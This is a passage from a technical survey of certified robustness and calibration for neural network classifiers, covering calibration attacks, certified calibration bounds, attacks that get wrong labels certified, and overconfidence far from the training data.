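The linear upper bound is even worse than the constant one here. Wei and colleagues prove that the upper bound from exp(−ln q) is never looser than the one from 1/q, for any number of classes. They prove the same for the lower bounds with two classes, but with more classes either lower bound can be tighter.

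They tested an ensemble for CIFAR-10 as well as the handwritten-digit one. They prove an upper limit on the worst score, so the true worst case may be better than this limit. The table shows their average results using the lower bound from 1/q and the upper bound from exp(−ln q). The last row gives the scores of a classifier that assigns every class a probability of 0.1.

| Radius | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
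|---|---|---|
| 0 (measured) | 1.538 | 0.690 |
| 2/256 | at most 2.014 | at most 0.917 |
| 3/256 | at most 2.433 | at most 1.114 |
| 4/256 | at most 2.940 | at most 1.324 |
| Equal probabilities | 2.303 | 0.900 |

At radius 3/256 and above, the ensemble's guaranteed cross-entropy is worse than that of a classifier that ignores the image. The guaranteed Brier score is already worse at 2/256. Replacing earlier linear bounds on softmax with better ones lowered the guaranteed cross-entropy at 4/256 by only about 5 percent, from 3.087 to 2.940. Some of the remaining slack comes from the hidden layers, where the method also relaxes every ReLU that can switch between active and inactive. The Brier score needs a further approximation because it is convex and the solver has to maximise it.

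The bounds made a larger difference inside attention layers. Wei and colleagues replaced the curved functions with tangent planes, which are still valid bounds and can be used by a CROWN-style verifier. On a medium-sized attention network for handwritten digits, they certified argmax robustness for 71.6 percent of 500 images at radius 5/256, compared with 30.0 percent using the earlier linear bounds.

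### When confidence is not trustworthy

All of these properties can be misleading if the network's confidence is badly calibrated. A network that is never confident satisfies global robustness trivially, because no input meets the condition conf(x) > κ. Relaxed robustness has the same weakness. A developer could pass either test by raising the softmax temperature, without changing any predictions.

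Lowering the temperature can make relaxed robustness fail. In the toy network's ball of radius 0.15, the wrong label's confidence is at most 0.417, so the property holds for the threshold τ = 0.5. At a temperature of 0.1, that label's confidence reaches 0.878 at the corner, and the property fails.

When Afzal and colleagues set τ₁ for strong robustness to about 57 percent, every handwritten-digit query passed trivially because the network's confidence at the centre was always lower. They had to reduce τ₁ to 22 percent to get a meaningful test. The traffic-sign networks, however, had 100 percent confidence at every centre, so a threshold of 80 percent is a very different requirement for these two groups of networks.

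Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that low-confidence networks can be vacuously safe, but argue that an accurate network with low confidence is undesirable anyway and that reducing calibration errors is a separate field of research. Teuber and colleagues also mention calibration, but add that their method relies on the confidence of a reference network that the user already trusts.

The calibration argument is only partly convincing, because calibration is an average over inputs like those in the test data, while global robustness covers the entire input space, including inputs unlike any real case. A network can be well calibrated on real loan applications and still be confidently wrong on unusual ones. Good calibration on ordinary inputs also doesn't guarantee good calibration on perturbed ones.

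Teuber and colleagues' reply is stronger because their guarantee compares two networks. If the original network is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate shows that the pruned network makes the same mistake. That may not be useful, but pruning has not introduced a new error. Poor calibration affects which inputs the guarantee covers, but the guarantee still holds for those inputs.

With two classes, a user can also restate a global robustness proof in terms of the logit margin instead of confidence. A threshold of 0.75 for the German credit network corresponds to a logit margin of ln 3, or about 1.10. If the bank later recalibrates the network with a temperature of 2, the same proof holds for confidences above 0.63. With a temperature of 0.5, it holds above 0.90. The proof covers the same inputs in each case.

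With more than two classes, the conversion is no longer exact because confidence depends on all the rival logits. But if a linear proof covers all inputs whose top logit leads every rival by at least t, then after recalibration with temperature T it still covers every input with a confidence of at least σ(t/T). Strong robustness needs a new calculation from the margins because it sets a minimum on the probability itself.

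## Calibration under attack

In a calibrated classifier, about 80 percent of the predictions made with confidence 0.8 are correct, and the same holds for every other level:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p

Calibration only makes sense for a population of inputs, because a single prediction is either right or wrong and can't show whether a confidence of 0.8 is appropriate.

### Measuring calibration

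The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into M bins by confidence, often 10 or 15 bins of equal width, and compares the accuracy in each bin with the mean confidence there:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) · |accuracy_m − mean confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. The top-label version of the Brier score uses only the confidence p in the predicted class. It is the average of (c − p)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

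Suppose a verifier has certified the predicted label of each of 100 test inputs, and 80 of the labels are right. No attacker who stays inside the balls can change the accuracy, but the certificates are compatible with very different calibration:

| Confidence in the 80 right answers | Confidence in the 20 wrong answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.196 |
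| 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.126 | 0.061 |

With two classes, a temperature of 0.30 is enough to turn every confidence of 0.80 into 0.99. The classifier in the last row has a worse ECE than the one in the top row but a much better Brier score, because its confidence helps to tell right answers from wrong ones, which improves the Brier score but not the ECE.

### A distribution and a ball

A margin certificate covers one ball, while calibration depends on the distribution the inputs come from. Recorded margins can show how far the confidence at an input may move, but measuring how often predictions at that confidence are right requires labelled data from the setting where the classifier will run.

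Proving calibration takes many samples even without an attacker. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) derives guaranteed upper bounds on calibration error from samples, but determining the error to within about 0.02 takes about ten million of them, and the MNIST test set has only 10,000 images. The guarantee also holds only if future inputs come from the same distribution as the samples, and an attacker can violate that condition.

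Very small changes in confidence can make calibration much worse. Suppose an attacker who knows the true labels starts with the classifier whose confidence is 0.80 on all 100 inputs, then lowers the confidence to 0.79 on the 80 correct predictions and raises it to 0.81 on the 20 wrong ones. If 0.80 is the edge of a bin, the correct and wrong predictions now fall into separate bins, and the ECE rises from 0 to 0.33. The Brier score rises only from 0.160 to 0.167.

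### Attacks that keep the label

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first attack of this kind, in 2021. The attack lowered confidence in correct predictions and raised it in wrong ones without changing any label, so a user who watched only the labels would not notice.

*Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) studies several attacks on calibration. The underconfidence attack searches for a small perturbation that narrows the gap between the probabilities of the predicted class and the runner-up. The overconfidence attack pushes the predicted class's probability towards 1. Both discard any step that would change the predicted label. A combined attack, maximum miscalibration, makes the network underconfident where it is right and overconfident where it is wrong.

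The attacks targeted a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-100, the object photographs of Caltech-101, and German traffic signs. The attacker could query the network but not see its weights. The last four columns give the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Network and dataset | Accuracy | Before attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum miscalibration |
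|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 |
| ResNet, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 |
| ResNet, traffic signs | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.961 | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 0.947 | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 |

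The overconfidence attack improved calibration in four of the six cases. For example, the transformer on Caltech-101 was right 96 percent of the time with an average confidence of 0.83, so raising its confidence brought it closer to its accuracy. Underconfidence attacks can harm the calibration of accurate classifiers much more than overconfidence attacks can.

In theory, the maximum miscalibration attack can raise the ECE to 1 − a/K for accuracy a and K classes, by giving every right answer a confidence near 1/K and every wrong one a confidence near 1. That would be 0.99 for the ResNet on CIFAR-100, well above the 0.606 in the table. Obadinma and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of attack steps. In *The Confidence Trap*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point to a weakness in the underconfidence objective, which only closes the gap between the top two classes. The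 attack can therefore stop when each has a probability near 1/2, although the lowest possible confidence is 1/K.

Dang and colleagues attack graph neural networks, which classify items by their links to other items, such as accounts connected by payments. Their attack adds or removes links to push the probabilities of all classes towards equality. In their example, a fraudster's fraud score drops from 99 to 60 percent. The label is still "fraud", but the score may be too low to trigger an automatic response.

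These attacks are also harder to detect than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-100, the SpectralDefense detector separated ordinary adversarial images from clean ones perfectly, scoring 100 on a scale where 50 is chance. Obadinma and colleagues found that it scored 70.5 on the underconfidence attack and 52.3 on the overconfidence attack.

### Three ingredients of a calibration certificate

An attack shows that calibration can get at least this bad. Proving that it can't get worse than some limit takes a certificate, and Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, build one from three ingredients:

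1. A label certificate for each input, so that right answers stay right and wrong answers stay wrong.
2. An interval for each input that contains the predicted class's confidence throughout the ball.
3. The worst calibration score that any choice of confidences from these intervals can produce.

Strong robustness sets a minimum on confidence, so it would supply only the lower ends of the intervals. The upper ends matter for wrong answers, because an attacker wants the model to give those with high confidence.

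Treating the inputs separately loses no precision, because the attacker perturbs each one separately. Confidence varies continuously over a ball, so it takes every value between its minimum and maximum there. If the intervals are exact, an attacker can therefore set each input's confidence to any value in its interval, independently of the others.

### Intervals for a smoothed classifier

Exact intervals are infeasible to compute for large networks, so Emde and colleagues use randomized smoothing, the method Jia and colleagues applied to top-k membership. In the label certificate from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), each noisy copy of the input is one vote for the class the network predicts for it.

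Counting votes discards the network's confidence. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* that a vote cast with 51 percent confidence counts as much as one cast with 99 percent. They instead average the softmax probabilities over the noisy copies and use the result as the smoothed classifier's confidence.

Their simpler bound needs only this average. If a class has average probability e at x and the noise has standard deviation σ, then at every input within Euclidean distance R of x the average is at least

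Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) − R/σ)

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. The worst case is a network that gives the class probability 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, with the attacker moving the input straight towards the zero side.

Most networks are nowhere near this extreme, and a better bound uses the whole distribution of scores. Choose thresholds s₁ < s₂ < … < s_n, set s₀ = 0, and let P_j be the probability that a noisy copy gives the class a score of at least s_j. The average is then at least

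Σ_j (s_j − s_{j−1}) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_j) − R/σ)

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that gives the top class exactly 0.55 on every noisy copy. The average-only bound is the same for this network as for one that gives 1 on 55 percent of the copies and 0 on the rest, so at distance R = σ it guarantees only 0.19. With a threshold at 0.55, the distribution-based bound stays at 0.55 for every distance. In practice P_j is estimated from a sample, and with their settings of 100,000 noisy copies and a failure probability of 0.001, the guarantee at R = σ is about 0.51.

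They also found that the certified radius for the label was barely related to confidence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Many ImageNet images had a large radius and low confidence. They caution that their method does not guarantee that the confidence is calibrated.

### The worst case over a test set

The Brier score averages the squared error of each input, so the attacker maximizes it by lowering the confidence in every correct prediction to the bottom of its interval and raising the confidence in every wrong one to the top. If all 100 inputs in the earlier example have the interval [0.70, 0.90], the certified Brier score is 0.8 × 0.30² + 0.2 × 0.90² = 0.234.

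Giving right answers their lowest possible confidence and wrong answers their highest doesn't always maximise the ECE, because the two shifts can cancel out within a bin. Suppose 80% of the answers are right and every confidence interval is [0.81, 0.89], inside a bin that runs from 0.8 to 0.9. Moving the right answers to 0.81 and the wrong ones to 0.89 gives a mean confidence of 0.826 and an ECE of 0.026. Moving all of them to 0.89 gives an ECE of 0.09.

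The attacker's best strategy therefore depends on which inputs share a bin. Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program with a 0/1 variable for each input-bin pair. Each input must go into exactly one bin, with a confidence that lies in both that bin and the input's interval. They solve it approximately with an iterative method called ADMM, which takes minutes.

An approximate answer to a maximisation problem may be too low, so the result, called the *approximate* certified calibration error, is not a proven upper limit on the ECE. ADMM found worse cases than the two alternatives tested, with an ECE up to about 0.2 higher than the one based on gradient ascent, but even worse cases may exist.

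The certified Brier score bounds the ECE without the solver. Binning predictions can only cancel their errors, so the ECE is at most the average of |c − p|, which is at most the square root of the top-label Brier score. A certified Brier score of 0.234 thus limits the ECE to about 0.48.

The table shows results for smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers. Emde and colleagues compared standard adversarial training with a further round of training on perturbations chosen to damage calibration. For each method, they report the best values among models whose certified accuracy was within three percentage points of the highest.

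| Radius | Certified accuracy (%) | Approximate worst ECE, standard | Approximate worst ECE, calibration training | Certified Brier, standard | Certified Brier, calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86 | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.087 | 0.088 |
| 0.20 | 74–78 | 0.278 | 0.272 | 0.109 | 0.107 |
| 0.50 | 56–59 | 0.493 | 0.422 | 0.289 | 0.209 |
| 1.00 | 35–38 | 0.564 | 0.471 | 0.363 | 0.249 |

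At radius 1.00, the square root of the Brier score (0.363) limits the ECE to at most 0.60, close to the 0.564 that the solver found. At radius 0.05, the bound is 0.29, far above the solver's 0.109, so it is most useful when calibration is already poor. Calibration training helped at the larger radii, but on ImageNet the difference was only one or two percentage points.

These scores cover only inputs with a certified label. At radius 1.00 that leaves out a large part of the test set, and on the excluded inputs an attacker might change the label as well as the confidence.

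The guarantee is also statistical. If each of 500 ImageNet images has a 0.1 percent chance of a wrong interval, the chance of at least one wrong interval is 39 percent. A single wrong interval has little effect, because moving one prediction changes the ECE over 500 images by at most 0.004.

### CalCErt and the gradient at one point

Smoothing changes the classifier and requires thousands of runs per input. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, proposed a cheaper method that works on any trained differentiable network. It bounds the calibration error in each bin by a sum of three terms:

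measured error on clean data + allowance for sampling error + L·R

R is the Euclidean radius of the ball, and L is meant to limit how fast confidence can change. For each input, CalCErt computes the gradient of the confidence and takes its length as a local Lipschitz constant. L is the largest of these lengths in the bin. The method uses only predictions whose confidence is far enough from the bin's edges, to keep them from crossing into a neighbouring bin.

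A Lipschitz constant bounds the rate of change throughout the ball, while the gradient gives it only at one point. Softmax makes the difference especially large for confident predictions. Suppose two classes have a logit margin of 10 at the centre, and the margin falls by 90 per unit of distance. The confidence at the centre is 0.99995, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.0004 at distance 0.1. The margin actually falls to 1 there, and the confidence to 0.73. Bounding the margin before converting it to a confidence would have given the correct value.

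The sampling allowance, which comes from Hoeffding's inequality, also has a gap. The inequality limits how far the accuracy in a random sample can be from the true accuracy on the same distribution. CalCErt applies it to the difference between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack, but the inequality does not limit how many labels an attacker can change. A label certificate for every input would close this gap.

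CalCErt's bound is therefore an estimate, not a proof, and it sometimes failed in experiments. Fillioux and colleagues tested it on 11 medical image tasks at radius 0.1 and measured coverage, the share of bins where the error under attack stayed within the bound. On the eight tasks whose test images resemble the training images, coverage with vision transformers was between 0.90 and 0.99. Two simpler methods, which use the error measured on perturbed validation images as the bound, mostly had coverage below 0.5.

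For several attacks, coverage was about 0.90 or 0.91, so roughly one bin in ten violated the bound, twice the 5 percent failure rate built into the sampling allowance. Coverage was lower on the three tasks with a shift between training and test images, ranging from 0.23 to 0.57 with a ResNet-18. The attacks were bounded random noise and four standard methods for changing labels. None targeted calibration directly, so an attack like those of Obadinma and colleagues might violate more bins.

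The bounds are also loose. For the two smaller transformers on the eight unshifted tasks, the bound differed from the measured error by 0.32 to 0.50 on average, on a scale where the error can't exceed 1. Fillioux and colleagues describe the gradient as a first-order approximation and their work as an exploratory first step. The method could help spot bins where calibration is fragile, but a hospital shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

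### Are robust models better calibrated?

The evidence on unattacked images is mixed. Grabinski and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial training improved the calibration of ResNets. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) compared 11 adversarially trained ImageNet models with their standard counterparts and found that the adversarially trained models were slightly worse calibrated. Their average calibration error, on a scale that combines two measures, was 0.0068, compared with 0.0056 for the standard ones, but the statistical support for this difference was weak. Robustness and calibration had no significant correlation across all 326 models in the study. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues note that earlier studies used fewer and older models, which can lead to contradictory findings.

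In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason why robust networks can be either underconfident or overconfident. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with different limits on the Lipschitz constant. A low limit keeps the logit margins small, so the network is underconfident even when it is usually right, while a high limit allows overconfidence. The last column gives the share of test images with a correct, certified label at Euclidean radius 36/255.

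| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Tendency | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.0 | 0.047 | overconfident | – |
| Adversarial | 87.0 | 0.077 | overconfident | – |
| Lipschitz limit 1 | 63.1 | 0.230 | underconfident | 55.9 |
| Lipschitz limit 32 | 86.7 | 0.016 | slightly overconfident | 30.8 |
| Lipschitz limit 128 | 88.6 | 0.055 | overconfident | 0.8 |
| LiST | 86.6 | 0.008 | balanced | 34.5 |
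| LiST, larger margins | 76.9 | 0.012 | balanced | 63.1 |

LiST finds the Lipschitz limit automatically. After each pass through the training data, it computes the temperature that would best calibrate the network on held-out images, then divides the limit by that temperature. This tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident, until the best temperature is about 1. A variant trained with a loss that favors larger margins is better calibrated and has more certified images than the network with limit 1.

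Rescaling the logits with a temperature after training could also correct much of the underconfidence at limit 1 without changing any certified radius. The ECE values in the table therefore partly reflect the choice not to do this.

LiST calibrates the network on clean images only. Its limit on CIFAR-10 settled at about 35, which allows a logit margin to shrink by up to 6.9 within the certified radius. A prediction that leads its only serious rival by 8 has a confidence of 0.9997 at the centre of the ball, but only about 0.75 is guaranteed throughout it.

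Adversarially trained models are often less well calibrated than standard models, but they usually keep more of their calibration under attack. Emde and colleagues attacked the confidence of two ImageNet networks, one standard and one adversarially trained, with perturbations of at most 2/255 per pixel value. The worst attack raised the standard network's calibration error from 0.037 to 0.472, and the adversarially trained network's from 0.090 to 0.135. Another attack, which raised confidence, lowered the adversarially trained network's error to 0.009, so that network must have been underconfident before the attack.

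Obadinma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in three leading robust models for CIFAR-100. The models' ECE was already between 0.137 and 0.190 before the maximum miscalibration attack, which raised it only to between 0.209 and 0.248. The undefended ResNet-50's ECE rose from 0.052 to 0.606, but that model was more accurate, at 88 percent compared with 62 to 69 percent for the robust models.

Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training narrows the range of uncertainty an attacker can reach but makes the network underconfident. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), however, one attack targeted the entropy of the predictions, which measures how evenly probability is spread over the classes. At every strength of this attack, an adversarially trained model had lower accuracy and assigned less probability to the correct labels than the undefended model, although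 it was nominally robust to standard attacks.

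## Confident errors that a certificate does not exclude

An argmax certificate rules out a label change inside one ball around an input. It does not exclude attacks on calibration, which change the confidence without changing the label. The certified label may also be wrong, and the network may make confident mistakes anywhere outside the ball.

### A stable wrong label

Because the proof never uses the correct label, it can certify a wrong prediction. If the wrong label's margins are large, the mistake is provably confident throughout the ball.

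In an ICML position paper, Cullen (2025) uses the extreme case of a constant classifier, which assigns every input to the same class. Its predictions are robust at every radius, but with ten equally common classes it would be right 10 percent of the time.

Certified accuracy counts only inputs whose label is both certified and correct. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports an increase in certified accuracy from 89.8 to 92.0 percent at radius 1.25. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining 8 percent of inputs have a certificate for a wrong label. Someone relying on a deployed classifier would want to know, because they see the certificate but not the correct label.

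Leino and Fredrikson's results for standard GloRo Nets are detailed enough to calculate this share. A GloRo Net certifies every image it doesn't reject, so any accepted image it misclassifies is certified with the wrong label.

| Dataset | Images with a certificate (%) | Certified but wrong (%) | Error rate among certified images (%) | Error rate on all images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 79.6 | 4.7 | 5.9 | 13.8 |
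| CIFAR-100 | 36.0 | 7.9 | 21.9 | 52.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36.1 | 13.7 | 38.0 | 65.4 |

On all three datasets, certified predictions were right more often than predictions overall, so a certificate is some evidence of correctness on ordinary images. But this is a pattern in the test data that the proof does not guarantee. On Tiny-ImageNet, more than a third of the certified labels were wrong.

### When the correct label changes inside the ball

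A certificate for an image's correct label can still cover misclassified images if a small perturbation changes what the image shows. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples from α,β-CROWN in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025). In one, the network reclassified a perturbed handwritten 0 as a 6, and the image did look like a 6.

A new label counted as reasonable if about 30 percent of an ensemble of other classifiers predicted it. The new label was reasonable for 6.9 percent of the counterexamples on one MNIST network at radius 0.03, and for 1.95 percent on one CIFAR-10 network. Checking by hand raised these shares to 11.4 and 5.7 percent according to the paper's counts, although its text gives 12.86 percent for MNIST.

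A network that kept classifying such an image as a 0 could receive a certificate that covers this mistake. The study examined only balls with counterexamples, so it doesn't show how often this happens in certified balls.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a specification that lets the prediction vary among the labels that are reasonable for the original image according to the ensemble. This increased the number of certified MNIST queries from 1,572 to 1,682. The specification suits ambiguous images better, but it relies on the ensemble being right about which labels are reasonable.

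### Just outside the ball

Athavale and colleagues point out that local robustness guarantees nothing about inputs that aren't near the chosen one. Errors just across the decision boundary have low confidence because the top two classes are almost tied there, so a confident error has to lie further inside the wrong class's region.

Carlini and Wagner built this distinction into a widely used attack, published in 2017. To make a network predict a target class t, the attack minimises the size of the perturbation plus a multiple of

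max(max over i ≠ t of z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −γ)

The number γ, originally written as κ, is a confidence parameter. At γ = 0, the term stops falling once class t ties for first place, so it no longer drives the attack. At a larger γ, it drives the attack until class t leads every other class by γ.

For the toy network, the smallest ℓ∞ radius at which a wrong class can have a given lead is:

| Lead over every other class | Smallest radius | Input | Confidence in class 2 |
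|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | (0.875, 0.625) | 0.394 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | (0.85, 0.7) | 0.452 |
| 1 | 0.4 | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.576 |
| 2 | 0.9 | (1.9, 1.3) | 0.787 |

At radius 0.3, argmax robustness fails, but no wrong class can lead by 1. A verifier therefore needs separate queries for label changes and confident errors. An argmax query can stop at the first label change, even if the wrong class leads only slightly, and the result then doesn't show whether more confident errors exist. Finding those errors requires searching for an input where one wrong class leads every other class by at least γ, as in relaxed robustness.

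If the network's margins change slowly, a certificate for the smaller ball limits how close to the ball a confident error can be. Suppose each margin has Lipschitz constant K. The certified label has the highest logit at the edge of the ball, so an input must be at least γ/K beyond the edge for another label to lead by γ. With two classes, 99 percent confidence requires a lead of 4.6. Such an error must be at least 0.46 beyond the edge if K is 10, but it could be as close as 0.0046 if K is 1,000.

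### Misclassified images with large certified radii

On ordinary images, a large certified radius might reasonably increase a user's trust in the label. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) showed in *Breaking certified defenses* that an attacker can exploit that trust. Standard attacks look for the smallest change that alters the label, so the resulting image lies near the decision boundary and is unlikely to be certified. Their Shadow Attack allows a much larger total change but keeps it smooth and nearly neutral in colour, so that it is hard to notice. It aims for a point well inside a wrong class's region, where the wrong label can be certified.

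They first tested the attack on classifiers protected by randomized smoothing. The table shows the average certified Euclidean radius for unmodified images and for the misclassified images the attack produced.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Unmodified images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
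| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images have larger radii on average, but on ImageNet this is true only at the lowest noise level, and barely. For each ImageNet image, they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, which may have kept the radii down. Adversarial training of the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.5 raised the average radius for unmodified images to 0.60, still below the 0.65 for attacked ones.

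The second test used CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP, whose certificates come from deterministic bounds, not sampling. The averages below are calculated from the paper's error rates.

| Radius and networks | Unmodified images: right and certified (%) | Attacked images: wrong and certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, small | 42.5 | 46.1 |
| 2/255, large | 46.1 | 50.2 |
| 8/255, small | 27.9 | 33.1 |
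| 8/255, large | 28.8 | 32.7 |

In all four groups, the networks certified wrong labels for attacked images more often than right labels for unmodified ones. The paper's text gives only about 15 percent for attacked images at 2/255, which contradicts its table.

These certificates are all correct. Each covers a ball around the altered image, and the original lies outside that ball. If the original also has a certificate, the two balls cannot overlap, because the network labels them differently. The attacker must therefore change the image by at least the sum of the two radii.

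The sum of the two radii can be smaller than a change people would notice. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) reports an ImageNet photograph with a certified radius of 0.40 and an altered version with a wrong label and a radius of 1.23. The change between them has a Euclidean length of 4, well above the required minimum of 1.63. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this change would shift each value by less than 3 of its 255 levels. The Shadow Attack needed a change of 13.28 on the same photograph.

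Vo and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies to compute each radius. When every copy receives the same label at σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.23, the largest this procedure allows. The altered photograph therefore probably had the strongest possible certificate for the wrong class.

The GhostCert attack changes only the parts of the image that matter most for the classification. Its developers tested it on ImageNet against a smoothed network, a smoothed ensemble of three networks, and DensePure, which uses a diffusion model to remove noise before classifying. At σ = 0.25, GhostCert made the ensemble certify a label of the attacker's choice for more than 80 percent of the images, compared with just over 20 percent for the Shadow Attack. Against DensePure, which they still consider the most effective of the three defences, it succeeded on 30 to 100 percent of images, depending on how large a change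 they allowed.

The DensePure figures are for untargeted attacks and may be too high, because the paper's appendix counts such an attack as successful whenever the image loses the certificate for its original class, including when the classifier declines to answer. The evidence that people can't see the changes is also limited, because the user study compared GhostCert's images with those from the Shadow Attack, not with the originals. Participants picked GhostCert's images as more natural in 58 to 74 percent of choices.

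The 2020 finding therefore still holds for newer smoothing defences, though more noise makes the attack harder. Against the ensemble at σ = 1.0, the certified radii for the wrong labels were smaller than those for the original images.

Certificates can also help an attacker search for adversarial examples, because the attacker can skip the certified ball. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that does this. It found the smallest perturbations 74 percent more often than comparable attacks, and its median perturbation was more than 10 percent smaller.

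### High confidence far from the data

Errors can also occur on inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as random noise or a photograph of clothing given to a digit classifier. These are called out-of-distribution inputs. Any label is wrong for them, so the best a standard classifier can do is spread its probability evenly. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks do nearly the opposite. If an input x is multiplied by an ever larger number α, the confidence approaches 1 for almost every x. The proof has three steps:

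1. The network's linear regions are convex and finite in number. A ray from the origin can't return to a convex region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region for good.
2. In that region, each logit has the form z_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the weight vector of class k.
3. If one class has the largest slope v_k · x, its lead over every other class grows without limit, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

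The theorem requires that no two classes have the same weight vector in any region, so that ties for the largest slope occur only for a negligible set of directions. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition. A violation would affect only the region where it occurs.

The toy network shows both outcomes. Multiplying the input (1, 0.5) by α ≥ 0.5 gives the logits (α + 1, 2α − 1, 0.5α − 0.5). Class 2 has the largest logit once α exceeds 2, and its confidence is 0.9997 at α = 10. But along the ray through (0, 1), h₁ stays off, so classes 2 and 3 have the same weight vector. Class 3 leads class 2 by exactly 0.5 however far out the input lies, and its confidence never exceeds 0.622.

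Confidence and the certified radius both grow along such rays, because the top logit's lead keeps growing while its rate of change stays fixed. At (10, 5), the toy network is robust up to an ℓ∞ radius of 1, eight times the radius at (1, 0.5). A verifier would therefore certify a larger radius for an input ten times further from the origin, even if the training data contained nothing like it.

Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays the rise in confidence. Rejecting low-confidence inputs doesn't catch these inputs, because their confidence is high.

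The theorem requires an unbounded input space, but pixel values stay between 0 and 1, so Hein and colleagues tested real image classifiers. They multiplied random noise images by the smallest α that gave 99.9 percent confidence, then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. They compared standard networks with networks trained by their own method, ACET, which searches near noise images for inputs that produce confident predictions and trains the network to be less confident on them.

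| Dataset | Median α, standard | Median α, ACET | Above 95% confidence in the valid range, standard (%) | Same, ACET (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7 | 0.0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8 | 0.0 |

The standard networks were overconfident on nearly all of these meaningless but valid images. ACET reduced the problem with almost no loss of accuracy, but it couldn't remove the growth in confidence along rays, and it gives no guarantee for noise images not used in training.

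The theorem still holds for any classifier built from piecewise linear layers. It doesn't cover transformers, because attention and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear. If the last layer receives normalised features, the logits have an upper limit, so confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 1. That limit may still allow very high confidence, so a transformer's confidence isn't necessarily low just because the theorem doesn't apply.

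### Proving that confidence is low

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, changed the classifier so that they could prove an upper limit on its confidence. Their method, CCU, estimates how densely the training data and a broad collection of other images cover each part of the input space. It then mixes the softmax output with equal probabilities for all K classes:

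p_i(x) = w(x) · softmax_i(x) + (1 − w(x))/K

In the experiments, the weight w(x) is the training data's density at x divided by the sum of that density and the density of the other images. Each density is a sum of Gaussians, which are wider for the other images. Far from all the data, the wider Gaussians dominate, so w approaches zero and every class's probability approaches 1/K. The mixing keeps the order of the classes at each input, so an argmax certificate for the original logits remains valid.

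The formula also bounds the confidence over a whole ball, because the distances from the ball to the centres of the bell curves limit w inside the ball, and softmax is never above 1. With ten classes, if w is at most 0.011, the confidence is at most 11 percent throughout the ball, whatever the ReLU network inside the classifier computes.

Meinke and Hein computed the largest such ball around each of 200 noise images, with a confidence limit of 11 percent, or 1.1 percent for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They then attacked other classifiers inside the same balls. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the confidence above the classifier's median confidence on real test images. Outlier exposure, one of the methods they compared, trains a network to have low confidence on a large set of unrelated images.

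| Dataset | Attack success: standard (%) | Outlier exposure (%) | ACET (%) | CCU (%) | Test error: standard (%) | Test error: CCU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
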